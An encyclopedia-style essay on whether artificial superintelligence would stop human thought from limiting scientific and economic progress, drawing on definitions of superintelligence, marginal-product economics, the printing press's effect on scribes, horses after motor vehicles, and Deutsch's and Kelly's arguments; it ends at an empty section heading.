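# Artificial Superintelligence and Whether Human Thought Would Still Be the Limiting Factor

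## What superintelligence means and what makes something the limiting factor

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial mind that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all intellectual tasks. The pace of science and technology has so far depended largely on how quickly people could think of things worth trying. Many writers expect that once machines think far better than people, progress may still be limited by laboratories, materials, energy or permission, but it will no longer be limited by human ideas, much as scribes no longer limited the supply of books once there were printing presses.

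The claim that human thought would no longer be the limiting factor has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, human thought becomes obsolete, and adding or removing it doesn't change what gets discovered or produced. In the weak form, people still contribute, perhaps very well, but nothing is held up when they don't. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to learn. In *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher wonders whether years spent on research, writing and thinking will turn out like practicing penmanship just before the printing press arrived. The researcher can imagine futures where those skills are worthless and others where they are invaluable, and can't tell which are more likely.

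### Definitions of superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Those activities include designing machines, which is why Good could call such a machine the last invention that people need ever make. But the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, so a machine could meet it by outthinking every individual alive and still be less capable than a large university.

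The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the modern term and also compared superintelligence with individual humans. He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and counted social skills and wisdom among those areas as well as creativity in science. It might run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify. Bostrom does not regard them as intellects, and they do badly at much that a single brain does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation.

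That exclusion makes sense as a matter of definition, but when the subject is progress, a machine should be compared with groups of people, because they do much of modern research. Large numbers of people divide up the work of developing a new drug or building a particle accelerator, so a machine that outperformed the best living chemist could still leave the chemical profession plenty to contribute.

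In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) with groups of people in mind. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Because the abilities of AI systems are uneven, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. An ASI is superhuman at virtually all cognitive tasks. This excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in a single domain.

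Genewein and colleagues make the bar concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on one problem. An ASI would reliably outperform them, and do so perhaps ten times faster. For a group of 20,000, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year. The experts may use only the technology and learning of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off date, the human team could meet any challenge by building an ASI and handing it the problem.

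These are rough thresholds on what Genewein and colleagues treat as a continuum. They borrow a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. They do not apply the score literally, but use it to argue that intelligence can keep rising well past the human range, and that exactly where AGI or ASI begins matters little as long as the two are far apart.

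Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually identically alone and alongside a large group of people. They decline to adopt it. It sets a higher bar than comparing the AI against people, potentially quite a bit higher, because people working with AI may keep improving on what the AI can do alone far into the superhuman range. They add that the definition makes it easy to overlook that, even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful ASI, it would still take people to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. In their view, this leaves human beings far from obsolete.

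A machine could outperform people and still benefit from their help, so the difference between the two tests matters for the claim about human thought. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of research output and a whole field of experts scores 10. These scores do not determine what the machine and the experts would score together. They might score 100 if the machine has already thought of everything the experts would suggest, 104 if the experts notice a few things it misses, or 97 if consulting them slows it down. A system could therefore meet the definitions given by Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues while leaving the strong form of the claim undecided. The obsolescence definition comes close to making the strong form true by stipulation, but it refers to a general score across many tasks, and people could matter a great deal in one small field while barely changing the average.

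The argument that people must still put an ASI to use is harder to assess. People might still judge and benefit from an ASI's work without contributing any thought that the work depends on, just as a diner can judge a meal without helping to cook it. But when people steer the work by choosing problems or rejecting results, their judgment is itself an input to production, and one can ask how much of it the work requires.

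As of December 2026, AI does not meet the threshold that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. Still, AI has settled several well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026, and by looser definitions ASI may already exist. Clifford Sosin, quoted in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, says that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental".

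### Marginal product

Biologists and economists both speak of limiting factors. *The Physical Environment*, an online geography text, defines the *limiting factor to growth* for plants as whichever basic resource, energy or moisture, is in least supply. That resource sets the maximum rate of photosynthesis. It is generally energy at high latitudes and moisture at low latitudes. A plant in the far north would die without water, but extra water will not speed its growth while sunlight is short.

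Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), using the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and proposes that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Where the returns are low, something other than intelligence is the limiting factor, such as data or the time an experiment takes.

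In economics, the marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when all other inputs stay the same. Penn State's *Demand for Labor*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of an imaginary toy maker. The first employee makes 6 toys an hour. A second raises the total to 11, a marginal product of 5, and a third raises it to 14, a marginal product of 3. The marginal product then rises and falls, but by the eighth employee it is negative, and the total drops from 28 toys to 27. Crowding is the usual reason for such a decline. Macmillan's *6.2 Production in the Short Run* describes a coffee shop with a single espresso machine, where each added worker leaves the others less use of the machine.

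An input can be important even if its marginal product is low. The toy maker gains nothing from the eighth employee but could make no toys if all the employees left. Someone who asks whether human thought still matters may mean how much a bit more of it would add or what would happen if it vanished, and these two questions can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Four positions an input can be in

Taking the two questions together gives four possibilities.

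| Status | Does more of it raise output appreciably? | Does output stop without it? | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting | Yes | Yes | Sunlight for a plant in the far north |
| Needed but plentiful | No | Yes | Air for a person at rest |
| Helpful but not needed | It still adds something | No | Fertilizer on soil that is already good |
| Obsolete | No | No | Lamp oil in a house with electric light |

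The strong form of the claim puts human thought in the bottom row. The weak form puts it in one of the two middle rows, both called "non-binding" here. The difference between those two rows matters to people because it determines what they could do by collectively refusing to supply thought. They could stop all production if output needs human thought, however little one additional thinker would add, but they could only reduce output if human thought is merely helpful.

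"Appreciably" is a matter of degree, so there is no exact point at which an input stops being limiting. In the plant and air force examples, only relieving the one limiting shortage helps. Many workplaces can benefit from more of several inputs, as when a toy maker might gain from either another employee or another machine. Most people would agree that human researchers were in short supply if doubling their number raised the rate of discovery by 60 percent, and that they were not if it raised the rate by a tenth of a percent.

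The human contribution is also measured against total output, which can grow. Suppose that people once made 10 discoveries a year unaided, and that machines now make 10,000. If people working with the machines add another 50, they are five times as productive as before, but their share of the total is only about half a percent. They could fairly feel that their work had never gone better, even though they no longer limited the pace of progress.

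### A laboratory with fifty tests a year

Imagine a laboratory that can test 50 ideas a year and whose staff come up with 10. It runs 10 tests, and 40 test slots stand empty. One more idea would mean one more test, and with no ideas there would be nothing to test, so human ideas are the limiting factor. Testing capacity is needed but plentiful, since a fifty-first slot would only join the empty ones. As a formula, the number of tests is the smaller of two quantities:

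tests = min(ideas, slots) = min(10, 50) = 10

The laboratory then installs a machine that supplies 1,000 ideas a year. With the staff's 10, the total is 1,010, and the formula gives min(1,010, 50) = 50. Testing is now the limit, so the laboratory can run more tests only by adding slots. If all ideas were equally good, human ideas would have gone directly from limiting to obsolete, because the machine could fill every slot without them.

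Ideas differ in quality, however, and a laboratory with 1,010 of them and room for 50 will pick the most promising. Suppose the weakest machine idea chosen has a 5 percent chance of success, and a member of staff has an idea with an 8 percent chance. Swapping one for the other raises the expected number of successes by 0.03 a year. That small gain makes human ideas helpful but not needed. If no human idea ranks among the best 50, human ideas are obsolete. In this laboratory, the disagreement between the strong and weak forms depends on whether the staff's best idea can beat the machine's fiftieth best.

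The answer depends partly on how many ideas the laboratory's equipment can test. With 500 slots, a human idea would need to beat only the machine's five-hundredth best, and with 1,010 slots the laboratory would test every idea proposed. Adding slots can therefore get more human ideas tested, even if the people and the machine stay the same.

Next comes a rule that a person must approve every test, and the staff can review only 20 proposals a year. Approvals enter the formula as a third quantity:

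tests = min(ideas, slots, approvals) = min(1,010, 50, 20) = 20

Thirty slots now stand idle. One more approval would allow one more test, and without approvals the laboratory would run none. Human thought is the limiting factor again, this time because the staff can't give enough attention to reviewing proposals. Their ideas are no scarcer or more valuable than before the rule. If the laboratory trained enough people to approve 60 proposals a year, the 50 slots would again be the limit, and human approval would still be needed but no longer be scarce. If it dropped the rule, reviewers would matter only to the extent that they caught mistakes the machine had missed.

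The reviewers set the laboratory's pace even if they are slower than the machine and worse at spotting a bad experiment, because the laboratory has committed to waiting for them. Whether their review is worth losing 30 tests a year depends on what they catch.

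## Historical evidence: printing presses and hand copying

In the imaginary laboratory, ideas were the limit until a machine supplied them in bulk, and then test slots became the limit. European book production changed in a similar way in the 1470s, and enough figures survive to trace the change in detail.

In the later Middle Ages, people who wanted a book usually ordered one. Booksellers kept little in stock beyond a few secondhand copies, and for each order they hired a scribe, an illuminator to paint the pictures, and a binder (Smarthistory, *Making books for profit in medieval times*). In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968) wrote that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little less than a year, and that copyists could not meet existing demand. More copying would therefore have meant more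 books.

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg set up a press with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz. A printer could set a page once, print hundreds of copies and then reuse the letters for another page. Estimates of the labor this saved vary, but all are large. *The war against printing*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, quotes the humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, who wrote that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year, or more than 60 times as much per worker. According to Our World in Data, the Ripoli press in Florence produced 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's *Dialogues* for three florins in 1483, when a scribe would have produced one copy for one florin, making the printed copies about 341 times cheaper each.

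### The decline of hand copying

Scribes stayed busy for another twenty years. The best evidence comes from manuscripts that the scribes dated. Paul Needham, a historian of early printing, counted these in five-year intervals, from a total of about 10,400 for the fifteenth century, as quoted in History of Information's *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*.

| Years | Dated manuscripts | Change from the previous five years |
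|---|---|---|
| 1436–40 | 583 | up 30% |
| 1441–45 | 589 | up 1% |
| 1446–50 | 688 | up 17% |
| 1451–55 | 822 | up 19% |
| 1456–60 | 949 | up 15% |
| 1461–65 | 1,001 | up 5% |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 | up 3% |
| 1471–75 | 800 | down 23% |
| 1476–80 | 531 | down 34% |
| 1481–85 | 389 | down 27% |
| 1486–90 | 309 | down 21% |

The count rose by half between the late 1440s and the late 1460s, while printing was spreading, and then fell by 70 percent in twenty years. The rise began before there were any presses, from 361 in 1426–30, so it does not show that printing at first brought scribes more work. Needham connects the rise with cheaper paper and with people copying books for their own use, such as the students who wrote out a Latin-German dictionary, but does not think the known causes fully explain it. The fall is easier to explain, because it coincides almost exactly with a jump in the number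 of printed editions, which were cheaper than a scribe's work and mostly easier to read.

Estimates of total output show how far printing outgrew hand copying. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates Western European book production over thirteen centuries. According to its totals, as reported in Reason's *How Printing Presses Ignited the First Information Revolution* (2025), scribes produced almost 5 million books in the fifteenth century. Printers produced more than 12 million from 1454 through 1500 and more than 200 million in the next hundred years. Scribes therefore averaged about 50,000 books a year in the fifteenth century, and printers averaged about 2 million a year in the sixteenth.

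Together, these totals and Needham's counts roughly date the changeover. If scribes dated the same share of their books throughout the century, each dated manuscript stands for about 480 books. On that assumption, scribes made about 100,000 books a year in the late 1460s and 77,000 a year in the early 1470s. Only about 350 printed editions survive from before 1470. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* puts the average edition of that period at 275 to 300 copies, so those editions come to about 100,000 books over more than fifteen years. In 1472 and 1473, printers brought out nearly 800 editions, or about 120,000 copies a year. Printers therefore began to produce more books than scribes in about 1472. That date could be off by a few years, because nobody knows how many editions have vanished, and estimates of everything printed before 1501 run from 8 million copies to more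 than 20 million.

Hand copying was thus the limiting factor until about 1470. If every scribe had stopped work in 1465, Europe would have lost nearly all its new books. By the late 1480s it would have lost only a small part of them, so copying had become helpful but not needed during the 1470s. By the sixteenth century it was obsolete for ordinary books. Printers still needed one legible copy of a new text to set the type from, and in that narrow sense handwriting remained needed but plentiful.

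A few kinds of manuscript lasted longer. Smarthistory reports that sixteenth-century scribes still wrote large choir books, which did not fit on a press, and handsome presentation copies for rich clients. Some collectors preferred manuscripts for their beauty and high value. Illuminators could also decorate printed books, and the Ripoli press sent them some of its copies, but woodcuts and engravings let printers reproduce pictures too. Many scribes went to work in printing shops. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, then went back to copying when his press failed. Eisenstein notes that most late manuscripts are copies of printed books, so even the surviving copying trade came to depend on printing.

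Outside the book trade, people wrote by hand more than before. Stallybrass, a scholar of early printing, argues that printing's most radical effect was to make people write. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates from the Church that remitted penalties for sin, with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499 and 1500 a single printer produced 142,950 of them for the monastery at Montserrat. A clerk had to fill in each one. This work did not require the skill to copy out a Latin Bible, so demand for handwriting grew even as demand for fine copying collapsed.

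### What limited the supply of books afterwards

Books became much cheaper. Jeremiah Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, collected prices from more than 1,600 market transactions. In the 1460s, 200 pages cost close to 100 days of an unskilled worker's wages, and by 1600 they cost less than one day's wages. Changes in the books themselves, such as format, account for about a third of the decline in printed book prices.

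Faster copying alone could not have done this, because payment for writing typically made up only two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript. For a manuscript that cost 90 days' wages, 60 went on writing and 30 on everything else. If copying became 341 times cheaper and nothing else changed, the 60 days would shrink to about a fifth of a day, but the book would still cost about 30 days' wages. Even faster copying would then save almost nothing, so further savings had to come from materials and from the way printers ran their businesses.

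Paper was the most important material. CSMC's *One of our goals is to provincialise Gutenberg* (2026), an interview from a manuscript research center in Hamburg, argues that Gutenberg could not have had such an impact if paper had not been replacing expensive parchment at the same time. Paper, wages and type were still expensive, and printers had to pay for them before selling any copies, so they needed merchants' money. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, partly credits the success of printing to investors such as Johann Fust, who funded Gutenberg's Bible.

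Printers also ran short of buyers. Eisenstein mentions a firm in Augsburg that printed 36,000 books when the city had half that many inhabitants. In Rome, the printers Sweynheym and Pannartz had so much unsold stock by 1472 that a bishop petitioned the pope for money on their behalf. Many presses failed around then in a crisis of overproduction. Of the about a hundred printing houses that operated in Venice up to 1490, only ten survived the century. Scribes who worked to order had rarely faced this problem, because each book had a buyer before they started copying it.

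Large institutions could remove the risk by ordering in advance. History of Knowledge's *Learning from Early Printed Books* (2019) describes how the Church, whose monks had once copied religious texts themselves, began to commission them from lay printers. In 1481 one abbot ordered 500 copies of a missal, the book of texts for the Mass. Such orders guaranteed the printer a price and gave the Church a say in what got printed, besides its powers of censorship.

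The book market grew over the longer run, and Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the growth in output after 1450 to lower prices and higher literacy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates from their data that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it, though it warns that the early figures involve heavy guesswork.

Once printing removed the limit set by scribes, the supply of books was at first limited more by money, paper and customers than by a shortage of new writing. Printers could draw on centuries of existing texts, and they reproduced old works faster than new ones. After they had flooded the market for classical and humanist books, they had to look for something different, and competition for readers made new texts more valuable and gave printers a reason to publish them. Printers brought out between 300,000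 and 400,000 individual works in the sixteenth century.

Readers' time became scarce as well. Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, had collected more than 15,000 books by his death in 1539. His librarian, Juan Pérez, said that a collection without a system for finding things would be "a dead library". Colón commissioned summaries of the books and an index of their subjects, so that a reader could follow one topic through many volumes. Hardly anyone had needed this intellectual work when a good library held a few hundred books.

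### Authors, correctors and professors

Cheap copies did little to raise most authors' income from sales. Printers pirated one another's texts, and an author could seldom claim money for an edition printed in another city. Dittmar notes that a few writers, such as Erasmus and Martin Luther, became superstars, but that book sales did not generally bring high incomes in the 1500s.

Scholars gained through their salaries instead. Dittmar gathered about 8,000 yearly salary records from Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. The median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing and about twice as much after it. Professors of scientific subjects, which Dittmar defines to include medicine, astronomy and mathematics, received the largest increases. A professor's pay also tended to jump after a scientific publication.

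There are good reasons why printing might have had this effect. Eisenstein points out that scholars no longer had to travel from library to library to consult different books, and could compare texts side by side. Print also made reputations, and universities and rulers competed for people with famous names. Galileo rushed his telescope observations into print in 1610 because he feared that someone else would publish first. Books had become cheaper and scholarship had a larger audience, so an additional good scholar was worth more.

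Dittmar's evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the university towns that became centers of science all acquired presses at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group of towns without presses. The argument depends mainly on timing. Professors' pay had been stable relative to workers' wages before printing, and it rose before the Reformation and before Columbus reached the Americas. In later research, Dittmar's team found that competition among printers shaped many of the changes that people attribute to the technology itself, according to *Printing money*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

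Correctors, who checked texts for errors, mattered more once a single mistake could appear in hundreds of copies. In 1499 Philippus Beroaldus, who lectured at Bologna University, signed a contract for 1,200 copies of Apuleius's *Golden Ass*. He supplied the paper, the text and the proofreading, and promised to promote the edition in his lectures. But books could sell without such care. According to Engelsberg Ideas, an extremely inaccurate edition of Ovid published in Bologna displaced a far better one published in Rome a few months later, because the Bologna edition came out first. Skilled correction improved the books but was not needed, because it did not determine how many came out.

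### Thinking as the new penmanship

*practicing my handwriting in 1439* asks whether research and writing are about to go the way of penmanship, but its choice of year makes the decline of hand copying sound more sudden than it was. Someone who took up copying in 1439 would have joined a trade that kept growing for thirty years. The unlucky copyists started around 1468, when business had never been better and presses had already been running for more than a decade. Strong current demand for a skill is therefore poor evidence that the demand will last.

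An online essay about the future of thinking work compares the printing press with three other cases. It sorts all four by whether the new technology helps workers or replaces them, and by whether demand grows enough to make up for the labor saved.

| | Employment grows, in the old trade or its successor | Employment shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| The technology makes workers more productive | Authors after the printing press | Farmers after mechanization |
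| The technology replaces the whole job | Human computers, succeeded by programmers | The ice trade, succeeded by refrigerator makers |

Mechanized farming made each farmer far more productive, but people did not eat correspondingly more, so the number of farmers fell even as their incomes rose. Calculators helped human computers, the people who did long calculations by hand, until electronic machines took over the whole job, but programming those machines became a much larger occupation. The ice trade, by the essay's account, once employed hundreds of thousands of people to cut natural ice and ship it around the world. Artificial ice plants and then home refrigerators ended the trade by the Second World War, and making refrigerators never employed as many people.

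Demand matters because the number of workers needed equals total output divided by output per worker. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers buy twenty times as much, employment doubles, but if they buy only twice as much, it falls by four-fifths. Sixteenth-century printers produced about forty times as many books a year as fifteenth-century scribes. If one printing worker replaced 60 copyists, the labor of reproducing books fell by a third, and if one replaced 341, it fell by almost nine-tenths. By that measure, the labor needed for copying fell, as it did in farming, though the labor devoted to writing books may have grown.

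The essay considers the printing press the most hopeful of its four historical examples for writers and researchers. It predicts that AI will take over literature reviews, data analysis and prose, which now account for most of the value of their work, but says the profession could still grow if readers want enough of the very best writing.

The essay originally said that the most valuable contribution of authors in 1400 was their handwriting, and that they must have been terrified of the press. A commenter objected that authors and scribes were mostly different people. Geoffrey Chaucer, for example, did not write out a hundred copies of each installment of the *Canterbury Tales* himself. Authors were not paid for the copies scribes made, so they had little reason to mind if scribes lost their jobs and some reason to be delighted.

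The essay's author accepted that the two trades were already separate and amended the argument. In the new version, copying made up most of a book's value in 1400, and authors might reasonably have feared a technology that made each book worth a fraction of its old price. Dittmar's figure of two-thirds supports the claim about value. The commenter still saw no reason for authors to be afraid, and compared them to people who hear that a substitute for parchment threatens sheep farmers. The essay's author replied that a large change in how books were made would bring uncertainty, and that authors could lose work if cheaper books did not attract more readers.

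The commenter has the stronger argument, and it affects what the analogy can show. The history of the press is closer to a case of one occupation losing its market while another gained. If authors had made their living by copying, it would be an example of workers who lost their main task and prospered at the one left over. Some people did combine the roles. The Venetian friar Filippo de Strata, who translated, copied and composed books, hated printing enough to ask the doge to ban it. Modern researchers also combine roles, since the same person usually reads the literature, analyzes the data and writes the paper. They might benefit when a machine takes over one of these tasks, but only if there is another that the machine can't do.

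### What the press left to people

Printing presses could copy a text but could not compose one, correct it or decide who might want to read it, which is why the shortages that followed printing created so much work for human minds. A superintelligence could do all of these things, so it would not leave the same work for people. Another commenter on the essay made this objection to all four cases, arguing that AI could also fill the jobs in any replacement industry and that, if demand grew, building more AI would be cheaper than employing people.

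Suppose printers in 1480 had owned a press that could also write better books than any living author, correct its own proofs and compile indexes like Colón's. Paper, money and readers' time would still have been scarce, but it is hard to see why universities would have doubled professors' pay. Cheap copying made good ideas more valuable because people were still the only source of them. A machine that supplied ideas cheaply would compete with people, even if it made laboratories or paper more valuable.

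Human computers, the people who once did calculations by hand, seem closer to the case of AI than scribes do, because machines replaced them at a mental task. But programming became a large human occupation because early computers could not write their own programs, whereas AI can. The history of printing is good evidence that the limiting factor can change quickly once a machine supplies what was scarce, but not that people will still do the task that becomes limiting next, because the press could perform only one task.

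The analogy suggests where some human work might last. Rich clients who ordered presentation copies in the sixteenth century wanted them handwritten, and even a better printed book would not have satisfied them. People may likewise want a poem or a letter because a particular person thought of it. That would keep some human thought in demand without making it a limit on science or industry, just as handwritten choir books and presentation copies did not limit the supply of ordinary books.

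### Horses after motor vehicles

Writers who expect a worse outcome for people often compare people with horses. The economist Wassily Leontief made this comparison in 1966, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) describes what happened before demand for horses collapsed. For a long time, that demand held steady or rose as technology improved. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart, but people shipped so much more that they needed at least as many horses. Railways later replaced some horse-drawn transport. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But railways also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses employed in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

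Motor vehicles and tractors ended this. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. The change was less obvious while it was happening. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, and a 1915 sales booklet assured farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not stop the decline. Comparative advantage did not stop it either, because a horse could be relatively better at plowing than at transport and still earn less than it cost to keep. Most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse.

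A commenter on that history adds that horses may even have become worse at their old work, because cities rebuilt their roads for cars and stopped providing places to tie up a horse. Similarly, in an organization where AI systems do nearly all the work and communicate mainly with one another, people might find it harder to contribute anything useful, even if they were as capable as ever.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI is unlikely to replace people the way engines replaced horses. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better, or worse, at others. People can also use new technology to become more productive, which horses couldn't do. And people own the AI, so they can spend the proceeds on things other people make. Tabarrok concedes that the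 argument would weaken if robots matched people at physical work without bringing large gains in income or technology.

These arguments are mainly about whether people could still earn a living, and they are weaker on whether human thought would still limit output. If machines' advantage over people varies by task, people have something to specialize in, but a machine that is vastly better at one kind of research and slightly better at another could do both without human help. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, Lowenstein applies the comparison directly to superintelligence and doubts that trade, or rivalry between several superintelligences, would protect people. If people do keep control of the machines, owning them could make people rich even if their thinking adds nothing.

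## Philosophical arguments: how far a machine mind could exceed ours and what people could still add

It is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to far surpass people at thinking, because minds can differ in how fast they think, how many of them work together, and what they are able to think of at all. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) names each kind of advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much better at thinking, roughly as people are better at it than chimpanzees.

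Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity". A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, but it might still have only the kinds of thought that people have. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand dog years would probably never reach a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like.

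### What machines gain from being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages AI systems have because they are digital, all of which grow as computers improve. An AI system can take in several books in seconds, and it can think faster with more or better hardware. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move from one computer to another, and people can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also pool their experience directly, by averaging the adjustments each one makes to itself as it learns. A surgeon with twenty years of practice, by contrast, has to pass on the skill through speech, writing and demonstration, and the student still needs years to acquire it.

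The number of AI systems alone could make a great difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing capacity, which counts both hardware and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Each AI system running today could then have more copies than there are people on Earth. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and that growth could slow.

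These are mostly advantages of speed and numbers, and they don't guarantee ideas of a different kind. Some people think enough computing would produce such ideas, because they see thinking as a search through possible explanations and plans, which more computing would widen. Genewein and colleagues point out that blind search fails even in chess, which has far too many possible games to examine. Strong chess programs depend on good methods for choosing which moves to examine. If the same is true of science, a machine would need better judgment about which ideas to pursue, as well as more time to pursue them.

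A superintelligence would also have limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, computing uses energy, and building things takes time. No mind can know what it has no means of observing, and some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. Any mind can also learn only so much from a given amount of data. Theorists describe this limit with AIXI, an imaginary learner that considers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. No learner makes fewer prediction mistakes than AIXI when averaged over all those hypotheses, but no real computer could run it.

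Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that neither people nor machines can predict the outcome of some systems without working through as many steps as the system itself does. A superintelligence could work through those steps faster than people, but it would have no shortcut.

It is hard to tell from these limits what would be out of reach in practice. A machine can't play provably perfect chess, since that would mean searching all possible games, but it can still play far better than any person. The limits also apply to people. They cap how far ahead a machine could get, but there is no sign that the cap is near human ability.

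### Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that machines could think thoughts that people could not. His argument relies on the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He argues that brains are universal in this sense, so the hardware of two minds can differ only in speed and memory, and that people can add to both, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers.

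In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch rejects the idea that some things would be beyond us even with such aids, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. He argues, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if people could never understand something, however much speed and memory they had, then part of the world would have no explanation. He considers that no better than an appeal to the supernatural. If Deutsch is right, machines could be superintelligent in speed and numbers but not in quality.

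In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Patel cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't perform tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from people with brain damage, they lack knowledge and a reason to acquire it. He compared them to someone who will never learn Mandarin but could if circumstances required it. Patel was not convinced, and also doubted that people could easily increase the speed and memory of their brains.

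*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that being universal in theory doesn't guarantee performance. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could run the same programs as a supercomputer, but in practice the supercomputer can do much more.

A commenter in the forum thread questions whether following a calculation amounts to understanding it. As a small child, the commenter could have learned to carry out the operations of formal logic without knowing what they were for. With enough added hardware, the commenter's future self might understand anything, but might be unable to explain it to the present one. According to another comment, people can't confirm that they can explain everything, because they can't think of the ideas they are unable to have.

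Whichever side of this dispute is right, human thought would not be the limiting factor in research if machines thought a million times faster than people. One hour of a machine's work would then take a person about 114 years of uninterrupted thought. If Deutsch is right that a machine can have only the kinds of thoughts that people can have, people could understand each result in principle, but they would rarely reach one first, and progress would depend little on them. If he is wrong and the machine also thinks more deeply, progress would depend on them even less.

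Deutsch could answer that people would use the same technology to speed themselves up. But nobody knows how to make a person think a million times faster, and if someone did it, nearly all the thinking would happen in the added hardware. Whether that would still be human thought is partly a matter of definition.

The argument supports a modest role for people who don't enhance themselves. If their ideas come from the same range as the machines' ideas, some will be good ideas the machines haven't had yet. If machines did as much thinking as a billion researchers and people did as much as ten million, people would supply about one percent of the thought, which would be helpful but not necessary.

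### Kelly's argument that intelligence is not one scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but neither is smarter than a person overall. Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. Industrial machines can together beat any person at running, lifting or cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly therefore expects AI to be valuable mainly because it thinks differently from us. To solve some of the hardest problems, people might invent a new kind of thinking and then combine it with their own.

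That would leave people with something to add, but it doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A champion decathlete can beat an amateur in all ten events even if no single number sums up athletic ability. Trade-offs don't guarantee people a role either, because a superintelligence need not have only one design. Genewein and colleagues allow it to consist of millions of instances, which could include a specialist for every kind of problem. Kelly's example of industrial machines supports this reply, since an excavator could displace ditch diggers without being able to weave cloth. People would have something to add only in the kinds of thinking for which nobody had built a good machine.

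Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum. On the separate scales Kelly proposes, people are plainly not at the maximum in memory or arithmetic. Some limits on the brain may have little to do with thought. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy. Good also considered whether very large brains, like very large companies and countries, become too hard to organize. That could limit machines too, though Good thought there were better explanations for why people are not more intelligent.

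### The abstraction barrier

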